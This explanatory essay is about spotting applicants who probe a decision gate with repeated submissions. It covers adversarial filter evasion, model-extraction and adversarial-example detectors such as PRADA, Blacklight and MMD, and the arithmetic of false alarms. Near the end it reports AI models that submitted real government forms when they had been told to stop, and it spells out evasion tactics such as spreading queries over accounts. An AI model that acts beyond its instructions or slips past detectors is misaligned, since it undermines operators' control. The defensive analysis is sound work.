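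| Share of forms that the office refuses | Chance of a flag within eight forms | Chance of a flag if the submitter continues until a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 0.8% | About 6% |
| 60% | 3% | About 30% |
| 80% | 21% | About 94% |

A change in the office's standards could move many honest people down this table at once. If a stricter ceiling raised their refusal rate from 40% to 50%, the chance of an eventual false alarm would increase about eightfold, even if nobody behaved differently. Computer networks have a similar problem. *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Alsaleh and van Oorschot, 2011) re-examines the method because machines and services on many networks now come and go, so a legitimate visitor may try one that is no longer there.

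The assumption that probers fail 80% of the time can also be wrong. It is reasonable for random guessing, but a person who halves the range after each answer gets roughly as many approvals as refusals. In the six-form search, the office refused, approved, approved, refused, refused and approved. The score starts at 1 and moves to 2, 0.67, 0.22, 0.44, 0.89 and finally 0.30. The test therefore favours honest revision by more than three to one, even though the six forms have located the ceiling to within 1,500.

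The calculation also treats each answer as independent of the others. Honest revision breaks this assumption because a person who fixes the fault should have a better chance the next time. A search also breaks it because the submitter bases each form on the previous answer. The score ignores both kinds of dependence, which could be used to separate the two groups.

An office that still wants to use the test should reset a submitter's score after clearing them. In the original version, a verdict is final, so three easy approvals would exempt a submitter from further checks. The office should also leave exact copies out of the score, just as Jung and colleagues counted only the first attempt at each address. They warn that a scanner can keep its score down by mixing in attempts that are sure to succeed, and an applicant could do the same with forms that are sure to pass.

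*Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections* (Schechter, Jung and Berger, 2004) combines the sequential test with a limit on connection rate. A rate limit restricts how much a submitter can learn before the test reaches a result.

### Probing a spam filter

Spam filters differ from card payments in that the sender normally gets no answer. The filter either delivers a message or diverts it, and only the recipient can see which. A sender who wants to learn how the filter decides therefore needs a test account that the same filter protects.

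In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek worked out how many test messages this would take. They considered *linear* filters, which give each feature of a message, such as a word, a positive or negative weight, and block the message if the weights add up to more than a threshold. An office does much the same calculation when it lets a strong point on one criterion make up for a weak one on another.

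The sender in their model doesn't need to know the whole filter. The aim is to find a message that passes and differs as little as possible from the one the sender would like to send. Each change has a cost, because a disguised advertisement sells less. Lowd and Meek proved different results for two kinds of features:

- If the features are numbers, the sender can get as close as desired to the cheapest message that passes. The number of queries is *polynomial*, meaning that it grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features and the length of the figures involved. For each feature, the search resembles the one for the income ceiling, where doubling the precision takes about one more query.
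- If each feature is simply present or absent, even working out whether a given feature can ever affect the result is NP-complete. No known method solves all problems of this type without the work growing out of control as they get larger. But if every change costs the same, a polynomial number of queries is still enough to find a passing message with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

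The second result means that complicated criteria may not offer much protection. A reviewer can be fairly easy to get past even when its criteria are practically impossible to work out in full.

The proof for numerical features also shows that the easiest way past the filter is to change a single feature, the one with the most weight relative to the difficulty of changing it. At a permit office with a scoring system, that would be the field that improves the score most for the least trouble or risk. An operator can work out which field this is and check it against documents first. It may well be an undeclared debt, which Berg and colleagues thought was among the easiest things for the European bank's loan officers to manipulate.

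A polynomial number of queries can still be very large. Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had sorted by hand, and simulated the sender 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 with a 1,000-word list to 261,000 with a 23,000-word list, and the maximum was nearly 6.5 million. More than half the time, the final message was within 17% of the minimum cost, and it never exceeded the minimum by more than 50%. The sender couldn't start the search in 16% of the runs against one filter and 28% against the other.

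These medians are 5 to 25 queries per available word. At the same rate, a form with 30 yes-or-no questions would take 150 to 750 submissions, though the simulation is a poor guide to such a small problem. Lowd and Meek say they designed the method to be easy to analyse, and that somebody who knows the subject could use far fewer queries. But they assumed a filter that always gives the same answer to the same message, and left open how well the approach works against one that makes random errors or changes often.

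Spammers need a test account to see whether their messages get through the filter. The mail provider runs both the filter and that account, an advantage few institutions have, so it could look for mailboxes that get thousands of slightly different messages. Mail providers do not appear to have said publicly whether they do this, or how they would tell a spammer's tests from a company's checks that its newsletter arrives.

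### What transfers to other gates

Most offices can easily start counting refusals by reason and approvals that nobody uses. Counting across institutions that apply the same criteria would also help, if they can overcome the legal obstacles to sharing records.

Withholding answers hinders a prober most, since nobody can search without them, but it is the measure least suited to a permit office. A mail provider can stay silent because the sender has no right to know what happened to the message, whereas a permit applicant has to know whether the permit was granted and, if not, what to fix. The office can slow the search by taking longer over repeat applications, much as Visa advises merchants to insert random pauses when they check an account. This also delays every honest applicant waiting for a permit.

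The limits themselves work badly for an office that invites refused applicants to try again. A shop loses little by stopping a customer after five attempts, because few people have an honest reason to make a sixth. To catch the applicant who tried six incomes, the office would need a limit of three refusals. All 19,900 honest resubmitters already have one refusal. If the office refuses 40% of their later forms and they persist until it approves one, about 3,200 of them will reach three refusals, compared with at most 100 probers. Nobody could use the count to distinguish the applicant who tried six incomes from one who needed four attempts to provide an acceptable land survey, because both have three refusals.

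## Detecting a search in the order and spacing of submissions

A detector that uses the order of the changes and the distances between them might tell these two applicants apart. One moved a single figure up and down in shrinking steps, while the other kept replacing a faulty land survey until it was acceptable.

Computer scientists have built such detectors to protect machine-learning models that customers use over the internet. Each input a customer sends is a *query*, and the model's answer corresponds to the office's decision. Some customers send queries to copy the model, and others to find an *adversarial example*, an input that the model gets wrong because of changes a person would hardly notice. Attackers usually find an adversarial example by working along the model's decision boundary, so their search is the closer parallel to the search for the income ceiling.

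### Unnatural distances between queries

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, looked for signs of model extraction in the distances between one customer's queries. Distances between random points in a limited space roughly follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and the researchers expected the distances between ordinary queries to do much the same. Somebody who is copying a model often creates new queries by altering old ones by a fixed amount, so a few distances occur far too often. Their detector works like this:

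1. The model assigns the new query to a class, such as a type of road sign.
2. The detector measures the distance from the new query to the nearest earlier one that the same customer sent and the model put in the same class. To save work, it leaves out earlier queries that were very close to others.
3. It adds this distance to a list for that customer.
4. Once the list has more than 100 entries, it sets aside any that are more than three standard deviations from the average.
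5. It computes the Shapiro-Wilk statistic, W, for the rest. W lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means that the numbers fit a normal distribution badly.
6. If W is below a chosen threshold, the detector raises the alarm.

With a threshold of 0.96, the detector raised no false alarms on a model that reads handwritten digits. It caught two attacks after 120 and 130 queries and a third after 5,560. The third attack took longer to catch because it began with 5,000 random queries, which contained no pattern for the detector to find, before searching for the model's decision boundary.

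The detector did worse on road signs. At a threshold of 0.87 it again raised no false alarms, and it caught three attacks after 430, 550 and 5,020 queries but missed a fourth. At 0.94 it caught all four but raised many false alarms in a test that imitated a self-driving car. The test used 207 series of 30 photographs, with each series showing one sign from a decreasing distance.

Those photographs are the closest thing in the experiment to honest revision. The car moves a little nearer between photographs, so each one resembles the last, much as successive versions of an honest application do. Juuti and colleagues accept that the detector may not be reliable enough for every use.

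The six income forms show another limitation. If "approved" and "refused" are the classes, the distances to the nearest earlier form are 10,000, 5,000, 2,500 and 1,000. A person can easily see the pattern, but W for these four numbers is 0.93, which is unremarkable in such a small sample. W also doesn't depend on their order, so it would be the same if the distances had grown instead of shrinking.

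### Too many similar queries from one account

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) used a simpler sign of a search, the submission of many slightly different versions of one picture. Finding an adversarial example requires such submissions, and ordinary customers rarely make them.

1. The detector stores each account's recent queries as embeddings.
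2. For each new query, it finds the 50 most similar earlier ones from the account and averages their distances from it.
3. If the average is below a threshold, it flags the query.
4. The operator closes the account, and an attacker who wants to continue has to open another.

Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the model's training images if they arrived in random order. Because this rate is per query, not per customer, a customer who sends thousands of queries has many chances of triggering a false alarm.

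They then ran two existing attacks. One follows the decision boundary; it needed 14,720 queries on average and was detected 288 times. The other estimates the direction in which to change the picture; it needed 325,200 queries and was detected 6,377 times. Both were detected about once every 51 queries, nearly the maximum rate for a detector that needs 50 earlier queries and starts again after each alarm. Both attacks always succeeded eventually, so the protection came from the cost of opening hundreds or thousands of accounts.

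SEAT, a detector from Zhang, Chen and Wagner (2021), applies a similar idea to model extraction. It judges a whole account by how many pairs of similar queries the account has sent. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) reports that SEAT can force an attacker to use up to 65 accounts to copy one model. On 13 collections of ordinary pictures, SEAT wrongly flagged fewer than 0.05% of accounts.

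Submitters who know how a detector works, or who spread their submissions over many accounts, can weaken all the methods in this section.

### Matching queries across all accounts

Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, compared every new query with those from all accounts, so that a search would remain visible when the attacker changed accounts. Their detector works much like MinHash:

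1. It rounds the brightness values in the picture, so that tiny changes disappear.
2. It lays the values out in one long row and cuts the row into overlapping pieces of 20 or 50 values.
3. It hashes each piece together with a secret random value and keeps the 50 hashes that come first in numerical order.
4. It compares these 50 with the hashes of every stored query, and flags the new query if more than 25 match those of any one earlier query.

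Li and colleagues tested five attacks on four models, and the detector caught every one. Four of the attacks lasted two to seven queries on average before the first detection, and the fifth lasted 19 to 48. When the system rejected every query it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

They also considered how the detector would do if attackers needed far fewer queries. To imitate this, they kept only a few evenly spaced queries from each real attack:

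| Queries kept | Attacks detected, from the hardest type to the easiest |
|---|---|
| 500 | 100% for all five types |
| 100 | 90% to 100% |
| 50 | 89% to 100% |
| 10 | 31% to 100% |

These are the best results on short series of any detector here, with a false positive rate below 0.1%. But Li and colleagues measured that rate on unrelated pictures, with no revised resubmissions among them. At a permit office, nearly all 20,000 resubmitters send an altered copy of an earlier form, so the same method would flag them. The method recognises variants, but the office would still need a way to decide which ones belong to a search.

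Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) show in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* that Blacklight can mistake honest queries for an attack when they resemble each other. They gave it 100 series of pictures from a fixed camera, in which each picture differed little from the one before. With its normal settings, Blacklight flagged all 100 series when the pictures were small and 96 when they were larger. Settings that removed these false alarms also reduced the share of attacks detected from 100% to 53% for small pictures and 41% for larger ones.

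Hooda and colleagues explain why better settings can't solve this problem. They prove an upper limit on the detection rate of any detector that flags queries for being too similar, given some assumptions about how it measures similarity. The limit falls when the operator demands fewer false alarms or when honest queries are more similar to each other. Permit forms are a bad case because an honest revision may differ from the refused form in a single field.

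### Whether each query depends on the last answer

Lee and colleagues therefore added a second stage. Someone searching for a boundary chooses each query based on earlier answers, whereas a fixed camera sends images of whatever is in front of it.

1. The detector groups similar queries, whichever account they came from.
2. Once a group has at least 15 queries, it takes the model's confidence score for each, in order of arrival. This is how strongly the model believes that the picture belongs to the class it gave the first one.
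3. It applies the Ljung-Box test, which checks whether each score is related to the scores shortly before it. If so strong a relationship would arise by chance less than 2.5% of the time, the detector flags the group.

This version detected all 100 attack series in the same experiment and flagged none of the camera series. It also flagged none of 100 series made by adding random noise to a single picture. In a separate test on mixed traffic, it detected attacks after an average of 20 queries for small pictures and 45 for larger ones.

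The submitter doesn't have to see the scores for the test to work. A permit office that tells applicants only "approved" or "refused" still knows how far each declared income was from its ceiling, and could use that distance as the score.

Honest applicants also change their submissions in response to the answers they get. The camera pictures were a fair test of whether the detector could ignore mere similarity, but they weren't revised in response to earlier answers. An application that improves after every refusal would have steadily rising scores, and the Ljung-Box test might well flag it. The experiment doesn't show how often that would happen.

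Lee and colleagues also describe an earlier method that counts queries near the decision boundary. A query counts as near if the model assigns nearly equal probabilities to its two most likely classes, and the operator flags an account that sends many of them. They object that the warning may come too late, because an attacker who is sending such queries has almost finished.

The income search shows this. If the ceiling is 32,000, the six incomes were 8,000, 12,000, 2,000, 3,000, 500 and 1,000 away from it, so only the last two were within 1,000. An honest applicant who earns 32,300 and keeps correcting small mistakes would report an income within 1,000 of the ceiling on every form. The count is more useful for deciding which series somebody should read than for deciding who is probing.

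### Comparing a window of queries with past traffic

The detector in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) checks whether a window of 1,500 text queries, taken as a whole, differs from a collection of past honest queries. It doesn't judge individual queries or use their order. The window can come from one customer, several customers or the entire service. The idea is that the queries in an extraction attack may each look ordinary even when their mixture of subjects and phrasing is unusual.

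The measure of difference is the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). It starts from a function k(x, y) that gives the similarity of two queries' embeddings, from 1 for identical ones down towards 0. For a collection X of m queries and a collection Y of n queries, the squared discrepancy is

MMD² = A + B − 2C

where

- A = [1 / m(m − 1)] × the sum of k(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all i ≠ j, which is the average similarity within X
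- B = [1 / n(n − 1)] × the sum of k(yᵢ, yⱼ) over all i ≠ j, which is the average similarity within Y
- C = [1 / mn] × the sum of k(xᵢ, yⱼ) over all i and j, which is the average similarity between X and Y.

If both collections come from the same kind of traffic, queries are about as similar across the collections as within them. If the average similarity is 0.30 everywhere, the result is 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.60 = 0. Now suppose the queries in a new window have an average similarity of 0.50 to each other but only 0.25 to past queries (these figures are invented). The result is 0.30 + 0.50 − 0.50 = 0.30.

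Random variation means that two honest collections rarely score exactly zero, so the detector needs a threshold. Liu and colleagues set it without using any examples of attacks:

1. Put aside 20% of the past honest queries to measure false alarms later. The other 80% are the reference.
2. Draw two random batches of 1,500 from the reference and compute MMD² between them. Do this 1,000 times.
3. Set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the 1,000 results.
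4. When a new window arrives, compute MMD² between it and each of 20 random reference batches, and average the 20 results.
5. Flag the window if the average is above the threshold.

A threshold at the 95th percentile should flag about 5% of honest windows, but it flagged only 0.3%, probably because the average of 20 comparisons varies much less than a single comparison. When Liu and colleagues used one comparison per window, it flagged 5.3%.

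They tested the detector on 14 pairs of hostile and ordinary query collections, and adapted several older detectors to work on the same windows. One of the others, the Mahalanobis method, averages how far each query lies from the centre of normal traffic, allowing for the usual spread. Some of the results were:

| Detector | Honest windows flagged | Detected with 5% hostile queries | Detected with 10% | Detected with 25% | Detected with 100% |
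|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

The older detectors did even worse without the adaptations. PRADA in its original form flagged 51.6% of honest customers and 49.0% of hostile ones, which is no better than chance. SEAT flagged 14.3% and 15.0%. Both had worked well on images, so an institution that receives text shouldn't rely on image results.

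The MMD result is strong, but part of it may come from detecting a change of subject. In several pairs, the hostile queries came from encyclopedia articles, while the ordinary ones were film reviews or news reports. At a permit office, a new AI assistant that rewords thousands of honest forms could cause a similar shift in the submissions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that honest traffic changes over time and recommend recalculating the threshold regularly.

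Liu and colleagues also tested two versions of one attack that they had designed to be harder to detect. In windows with 5% hostile queries, the detection rate fell from 84% to 70% for one version and 78% for the other. With 10% or more, it stayed at 100%. The changes also made the attack less effective, as the copied model's accuracy fell from 76% to 67% in both cases. They tested only one attack on one task, and they expect that a more determined attacker could do better.

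A more worrying test concerned the reference itself. An operator can't be certain that the past traffic was honest, so Liu and colleagues mixed hostile queries into it:

| Hostile share of the reference | Honest windows flagged | Detected with 5% hostile queries | Detected with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

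When 5% of the queries in the reference are hostile, a window with 5% hostile queries looks normal and a completely honest window looks unusual, so the detector mostly flags honest people.

The permit office would struggle to use this method. If its 100 probers send eight forms each and its 19,900 honest resubmitters send two, about 2% of all these forms come from probers. A window of 1,500 forms would take about two weeks to fill and contain about 30 from probers, well below the lowest share that Liu and colleagues tested. About 2% of the office's old forms would also come from probers unless somebody had removed those forms. Because the method detects only changes, it would miss a steady level of probing.

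### What works with 5, 50 or 500 submissions

Most of these detectors need far more data than a gate usually has. The relevant sample size is the number of submissions the operator can link to one submitter or group of variants, not the total received.

| Linked submissions | Methods that can run | Main difficulty at a gate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Matching near-copies, as Blacklight does | Honest revisions are near-copies too |
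| 50 | Similarity within an account, serial correlation of scores, counting submissions near the boundary | Honest applicants also respond to refusals |
| 500 | PRADA, MMD | Few submitters send so many, and those who do are often law firms or software acting for many people |

Five submissions are too few for any of the tests of order or distance. The office can recognise that the forms are variants of each other, but a person then has to read them.

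An automatic check on code changes might receive 50 versions from one contributor in an afternoon. That is enough for Lee and colleagues' test, which needs at least 15, but one too few for Chen and colleagues' detector, which can't flag anything before the 51st query. A contributor fixing a difficult bug might send as many, so the operator would have to measure how often the tests flag honest contributors before relying on either method.

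The MMD detector becomes practical with 500 submissions from one source. It detected nearly all windows in which at least half the queries were hostile, even when each window held only 100 queries, but it detected only 1.2% of 100-query windows in which 5% were hostile. Linking the submissions from one source and testing them together therefore works much better than testing everything that arrives.

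A law firm with 200 clients could easily send the permit office 400 forms. Comparing their text with all other forms would mainly show that the firm uses its own standard wording, so it would be better to compare them with the firm's earlier forms.

The office could also apply MMD to the changes between forms instead of the text. Each resubmission would become a short list of numbers, such as how many fields changed, how much the income changed and whether the previous decision was an approval. The formula works on any lists of this kind. This is only a suggestion, since Liu and colleagues tested embeddings of whole queries.

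### Signs in a short series

An applicant who sends six or eight forms leaves too little data for these detectors, so an office has to look for specific signs. The ones below are inferences from the two invented permit applicants, not research findings, and an office should check them against its own records before using them. Here is the income search again, with what the office could notice after each decision:

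| Form | Income | Decision | Range still open | What the office could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,000 | Refused | Below 40,000 | Nothing |
| 2 | 20,000 | Approved | 20,000 to 40,000 | A large change to one field |
| 3 | 30,000 | Approved | 30,000 to 40,000 | A new form after an approval |
| 4 | 35,000 | Refused | 30,000 to 35,000 | Another one, and steps that halve |
| 5 | 32,500 | Refused | 30,000 to 32,500 | The steps are still halving |
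| 6 | 31,000 | Approved | 31,000 to 32,500 | A third approval |

An applicant who is searching may change one field at a time, such as income, so that each new decision can be attributed to that field. Two forms that differ in this way are weak evidence of a search, because the applicant who added a land survey also changed only one field that mattered. Five changes in a row to the same field and nothing else are stronger evidence. A search can also change several fields at once, as when the European bank's loan officer changed both income and liabilities on the second attempt.

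Each change in the income was about half the size of the one before, and somebody correcting a mistake has no reason to shrink the changes this way. People who search less neatly won't halve each change exactly, so it is better to check whether each new figure falls inside the range that the earlier answers left open.

Every new figure falls inside the open range only if the refused incomes arrive in descending order and the approved ones in ascending order. With r refusals and a approvals at different incomes, a random order would do this by chance one time in r! × a! (r! means r × (r − 1) × … × 1). After four forms, with two refusals and two approvals, that is one in 4. It is one in 12 after five forms and one in 36 after six. For a search of eight forms with four approvals, it is one in 576.

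These numbers are weaker evidence against an applicant than they appear, because honest forms don't arrive in random order either. An honest applicant might declare 40,000, then leave out overtime, then subtract a deduction and finally be approved, which also puts the incomes in descending order. With four refusals before the approval, that order would be one of 24 possible. The office should therefore count how often honest series in its own files follow this pattern and use that rate as the comparison.

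A change unrelated to the stated reason for refusal can be a sign of a search. If the office refuses a form for lack of a survey and the next version has a different income and still no survey, the applicant hasn't tried to fix the fault. The six-form search wouldn't show this sign after its refusals, because the office refused those forms over income and the applicant then changed the income. The office would have to check whether anything supports the new figure, such as a corrected payslip. The changes on forms 3 and 4 came after an approval, when there was no fault left to fix, so they can't be answers to an objection.

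*Approvals left unused.* The office may have to wait until an approval expires to be sure that it is unused. But the office can see immediately if another form for the same permit arrives while an approval is still valid.

The most informative sign is probably a combination of these, where an applicant gets an approval and then moves back towards the figures the office refused. Forms 3 and 4 both do this. So did the loan officer, who got a pass with liabilities of €10,000 and then tried €19,000. An honest reviser normally stops at the first approval. There are exceptions, such as an applicant whose pay has risen since the approval, or a builder with permission for two storeys who wants a third.

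To detect a search, the office could also compare the time between a refusal and the next form with the time that fixing the fault would normally take. An applicant can't commission a land survey in an hour but can change an income figure in a minute, and the loan officer made four attempts in two minutes. This comparison works better for documents than for written explanations, because an AI assistant can rewrite an honest explanation almost instantly.

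The closest experimental support for these signs comes from Lee and colleagues, who found that a search leaves a measurable relationship between successive scores. They needed at least 15 queries to detect it reliably, and their searchers were computer programs. People filling in permit forms may search less regularly or give up sooner.

An office could ask a clerk to read a series only when it includes a new form after an unused approval and its figures keep falling inside the open range. The income search meets both conditions by the fourth of its six forms. The land survey series, which took four attempts, never meets the first condition because it ends with its only approval.

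## Setting the alarm threshold when most resubmissions are honest

How often that clerk reads an honest applicant's file depends on the detector and on how rare probing is. The permit office has 199 honest resubmitters for every prober, so a detector that wrongly flags even a small share of the honest ones can flag more of them than probers.

### What the flags would contain

The detectors that Liu and colleagues compared varied widely in accuracy. MMD had a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0.3%, compared with 77.8% and 7.3% for the adapted PRADA. The table applies these rates to a year of permit applicants and adds the invented detector from the small trial described at the start.

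| Detector | Probers flagged, of 100 | Honest applicants flagged, of 19,900 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 100 | 60 | 63% |
| PRADA, adapted | 78 | 1,453 | 5% |
| Invented trial detector | 80 | 1,990 | 4% |

The MMD and PRADA rates come from batches of language-model traffic that were either entirely hostile or entirely honest, so they only illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates for permit forms.

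The invented detector had a precision of 47% in its trial, where one applicant in ten was probing. At the office it is one in 200, and the precision falls to 4% although the detector hasn't changed. The general rule is easiest to write in odds:

odds that a flagged applicant is probing = (probers / honest applicants) × (true positive rate / false positive rate)

For MMD, the odds are (1/199) × (100/0.3), or about 1.7 to 1 in favour of probing. For PRADA, they are (1/199) × (77.8/7.3), or about 19 to 1 against probing.

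The formula also shows which improvement is worth paying for. If PRADA caught all 100 probers and kept its false positive rate, its precision would rise only from 5.1% to 6.4%. If it still caught 78 but flagged a tenth as many honest applicants, its precision would rise to 35%. For a detector that catches 80 of the 100 probers, the office would need these rates:

| Precision wanted | Honest applicants flagged in a year | False positive rate |
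|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80 | 0.4% |
| 90% | 9 | 0.045% |
| 99% | Fewer than 1 | 0.004% |

An operator should also check whether a quoted false-alarm rate is per form or per applicant. Suppose a detector checks each form separately and wrongly flags 0.3% of honest ones. An honest applicant who sends four forms then has about a 1.2% chance of being flagged at least once. The people who need the most attempts to get a permit face the highest risk, even if nothing about their forms is unusual.

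### When nobody knows how many applicants are probing

The office in the example has 100 probers because the example needs a number. A real office would have to guess, and the guess matters a great deal:

| Probers among 20,000 | Precision of MMD | Precision of PRADA, adapted |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 5% |
| 500 | 90% | 21% |

The office can work backwards from the flags. If it knows both error rates, then

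share of applicants who are probing = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

If 160 of 20,000 applicants are flagged, the flagged share is 0.8%. With MMD's rates, the estimated share of probers is (0.8 − 0.3) / (100 − 0.3), or 0.5%, which is the 100 probers. But if the true false positive rate were 0.6%, the same 160 flags would imply only about 40 probers, and at 0.8% they would imply none. When probing is rare, a small error in the false positive rate can create or remove most of the supposed campaigns, so the number of flags is poor evidence that a gate has a problem until somebody has read the files.

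### Refusal is ordinary

Many gates refuse most applicants, so a refusal reveals little about what kind of applicant someone is. The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, received 42,022 applications for its standard research project grants (R01s and equivalents) in the 2025 financial year and made 5,471 awards, leaving 36,551 applications without one (NIH, 2026). The success rate was 13.0%, down from 18.7% a year earlier.

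These figures cover all applications, so they don't show how revised ones do. Granted AI's *R01 Resubmission Strategy*, a company blog post for applicants, claims that NIH funds between 20% and 30% of resubmissions, against around 11% of first attempts. An operator should check those numbers with NIH before relying on them. Even accurate numbers would be hard to interpret, because researchers whose first application nearly succeeded are probably more likely to try again. But if the claim is roughly right, a detector that treated a second attempt as suspicious would target the group with the better applications.

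Granted AI also reports that NIH allows only one amended application. Such a limit gives a prober at most two answers on one proposal. It also hurts honest researchers who misread the reviewers' comments, because they can't amend again.

Most near-duplicates at Elsevier's journals were ordinary resubmissions after a rejection. This and the NIH figures support assuming by default that a resubmission is honest, but they don't establish that only one in 200 is probing at any particular gate.

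### Honest patterns that resemble a search

Some honest applicants will show the signs described in the last section. The table lists likely cases at the permit office. These cases come from thinking through the example, so an office should add those that its own clerks remember.

| Honest situation | Why it looks like a search | What could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A seasonal worker revises an estimate of the year's income | One figure moves up and down | Payslips for the months in question |
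| An applicant learns about deductions one at a time | The income falls towards the ceiling in steps | A document for each deduction |
| The refusal letter gave no clear reason | The applicant changes one thing after another | The letter itself |
| Two people in one household apply | Similar forms share an address and a bank account | Proof that both people exist |
| A carer or a charity files for several people | Similar forms come from one account | The clients' written consent |
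| A web page freezes and the applicant presses the button again | Several forms arrive within a minute | Identical contents, with no decision in between |

The first two cases are the hardest, because they involve the field a prober would vary. A detector can't resolve either from the figures on the form. But payslips would settle most such cases in minutes, which is a reason to keep the first step after a flag quick and simple.

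### A ticket-booking agent that looked like a bot

Software that acts for honest people produces patterns that no person would. In *The Tatkal test for AI agent Instinct*, Kawale (2026) describes asking Instinct to book a train from Mumbai to Pune. Tatkal tickets are short-notice tickets on Indian Railways, and sales for air-conditioned coaches open at 10 am on the day before the journey. Instinct had the journalist's login details and went to the railway's ticketing site, IRCTC, half an hour early.

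The agent had been rejected seven times in a row when sales opened and still had not gotten in. It retried in a fresh browser every 30 seconds, and was rejected 30 times in total across 22 browser sessions. The page loaded at 10.11. The agent found no Tatkal seats on its first choice of train, moved to the second within 18 seconds, and had a confirmed ticket 21 minutes after sales opened.

According to Kawale, the site's bot filter couldn't distinguish the agent from a rogue bot, and IRCTC blocks about 46% of its incoming traffic as suspected machines. The agent resembled a rogue bot because its attempts were frequent and regular, nearly all of them failed, and the fresh browsers could have been an effort to hide their common source. A limit of five attempts from one address would have stopped the agent within a few minutes. The sequential test, with the rates assumed for the permit office,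 would have raised the alarm at the seventh straight refusal.

The agent wasn't searching for anything, though. It kept requesting the same page, and Kawale reports no further attempts once it had the ticket. A detector that flagged only new submissions made after an unused approval would not have flagged it. The case shows that counting refusals can badly misclassify software that is merely persistent. It can't show how often the filter makes this mistake, because it covers one booking by one journalist and IRCTC didn't answer the newspaper's questions.

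The National Payments Corporation of India is building a system to verify AI agents. Verification would help an operator find out whom an agent works for, but not whether that person is probing, since a prober can have a verified agent too.

### Visa applications that nobody meant to file

A second case comes from Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which lists four kinds of behaviour that the company found in its models. One was submitting a sensitive form on a real website, which was neither honest revision nor probing. The company didn't name the affected organisations, partly because they had asked it not to.

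Separately, a US State Department official confirmed 20 applications for temporary visas from an Anthropic model under test, according to PJ Media, a conservative American news site. Nineteen came in one batch and one came at another time. HuffPost Greece adds that the applications were incomplete, and both outlets report that the department processed none of them. PJ Media dates the larger batch to August 2025, but HuffPost Greece dates it to August 2026.

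Anthropic's disclosure includes two accidents that could produce a batch like this:

- An unreleased model had to fill in a practice version of a government form. As Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* recounts, the practice version failed to open or the model closed it by accident, so the model went to the real government site and submitted the form there. This happened several times in one evaluation.
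- Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model submitted several times by mistake because it expected another confirmation page.

Neither account names the visa site, so the connection is plausible but unconfirmed.

The department made no decisions on the 19 incomplete applications from one source, so they revealed nothing about how a visa officer decides, and nobody was trying to fix a fault. An official who found them might still reasonably suspect somebody of testing which fields the system requires. An office that sorts its old cases into "honest" and "probing" therefore needs a third label for accidents like this one. If it labels them as probing, it will train its detector to look for broken software. If it leaves them out, it will underestimate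 how often the detector flags people who were not probing.

### The cost of a false flag and the cost of a miss

No precision is good enough or too low in itself. A flag with a 5% chance of being right may be worth a clerk's time if a missed campaign does serious damage. To make the comparison, let C_false be the cost of flagging an honest applicant, C_miss the cost of missing a prober, and p the chance that a particular applicant is probing. Flagging the applicant has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

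p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false flag, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%. With a false flag costing 1 and a miss costing 20, a year at the permit office would cost:

| Detector | False flags | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Invented trial detector | 1,990 | 20 | 2,390 |
| PRADA, adapted | 1,453 | 22 | 1,893 |
| MMD | 60 | 0 | 60 |

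The hypothetical detector catches four in five probers but still leaves the office worse off than having no detector. PRADA is barely better than having no detector, because its precision of 5.1% is just above the break-even threshold.

The rule applies to each applicant, so the office can do better than accept or reject a detector as a whole. Suppose that the income figures stay inside the open range in 80% of probers' series and 10% of honest ones. That sign alone gives p = 4%, which is too low. Suppose also that 60% of probers and 0.5% of honest applicants show both that sign and a new form after an unused approval. About 60 probers and 100 honest applicants would then meet both conditions, and p would be 38%. (These rates are invented, and the office has to measure the two signs together. Multiplying separate rates would be wrong if the signs tend to occur together.)

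The costs are hard to quantify. C_false includes the clerk's time, the delay, and the chance that the clerk wrongly concludes that an honest applicant was probing. C_miss should include only the damage that a review would have prevented. If clerks recognise half of the probers whose files they read, the benefit of a review halves, and the threshold rises from 4.8% to 9.1%.

C_miss also rises with the number of people who will use what the prober learns. Once a miss costs more than 199 times as much as a false flag, the threshold drops below 0.5%, the share of probers among all resubmitters, and the rule would have the office review everybody. The office then doesn't really need a detector and would do better to check every declared income against documents.

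The formula also does not account for how much time the clerks have. At 20 minutes a file, MMD's 160 flags would take 53 hours a year and PRADA's 1,531 would take 510. If the clerks can manage only 300 files, they should read the 300 with the highest p, even if many others are above the threshold.

### Why refusing needs stronger evidence than asking

C_false depends on what the office does after a flag. An honest applicant may never notice that a clerk has read the file twice, but will certainly notice losing a permit. If a miss still costs 20 and each action would prevent all of that loss, some invented costs give these thresholds:

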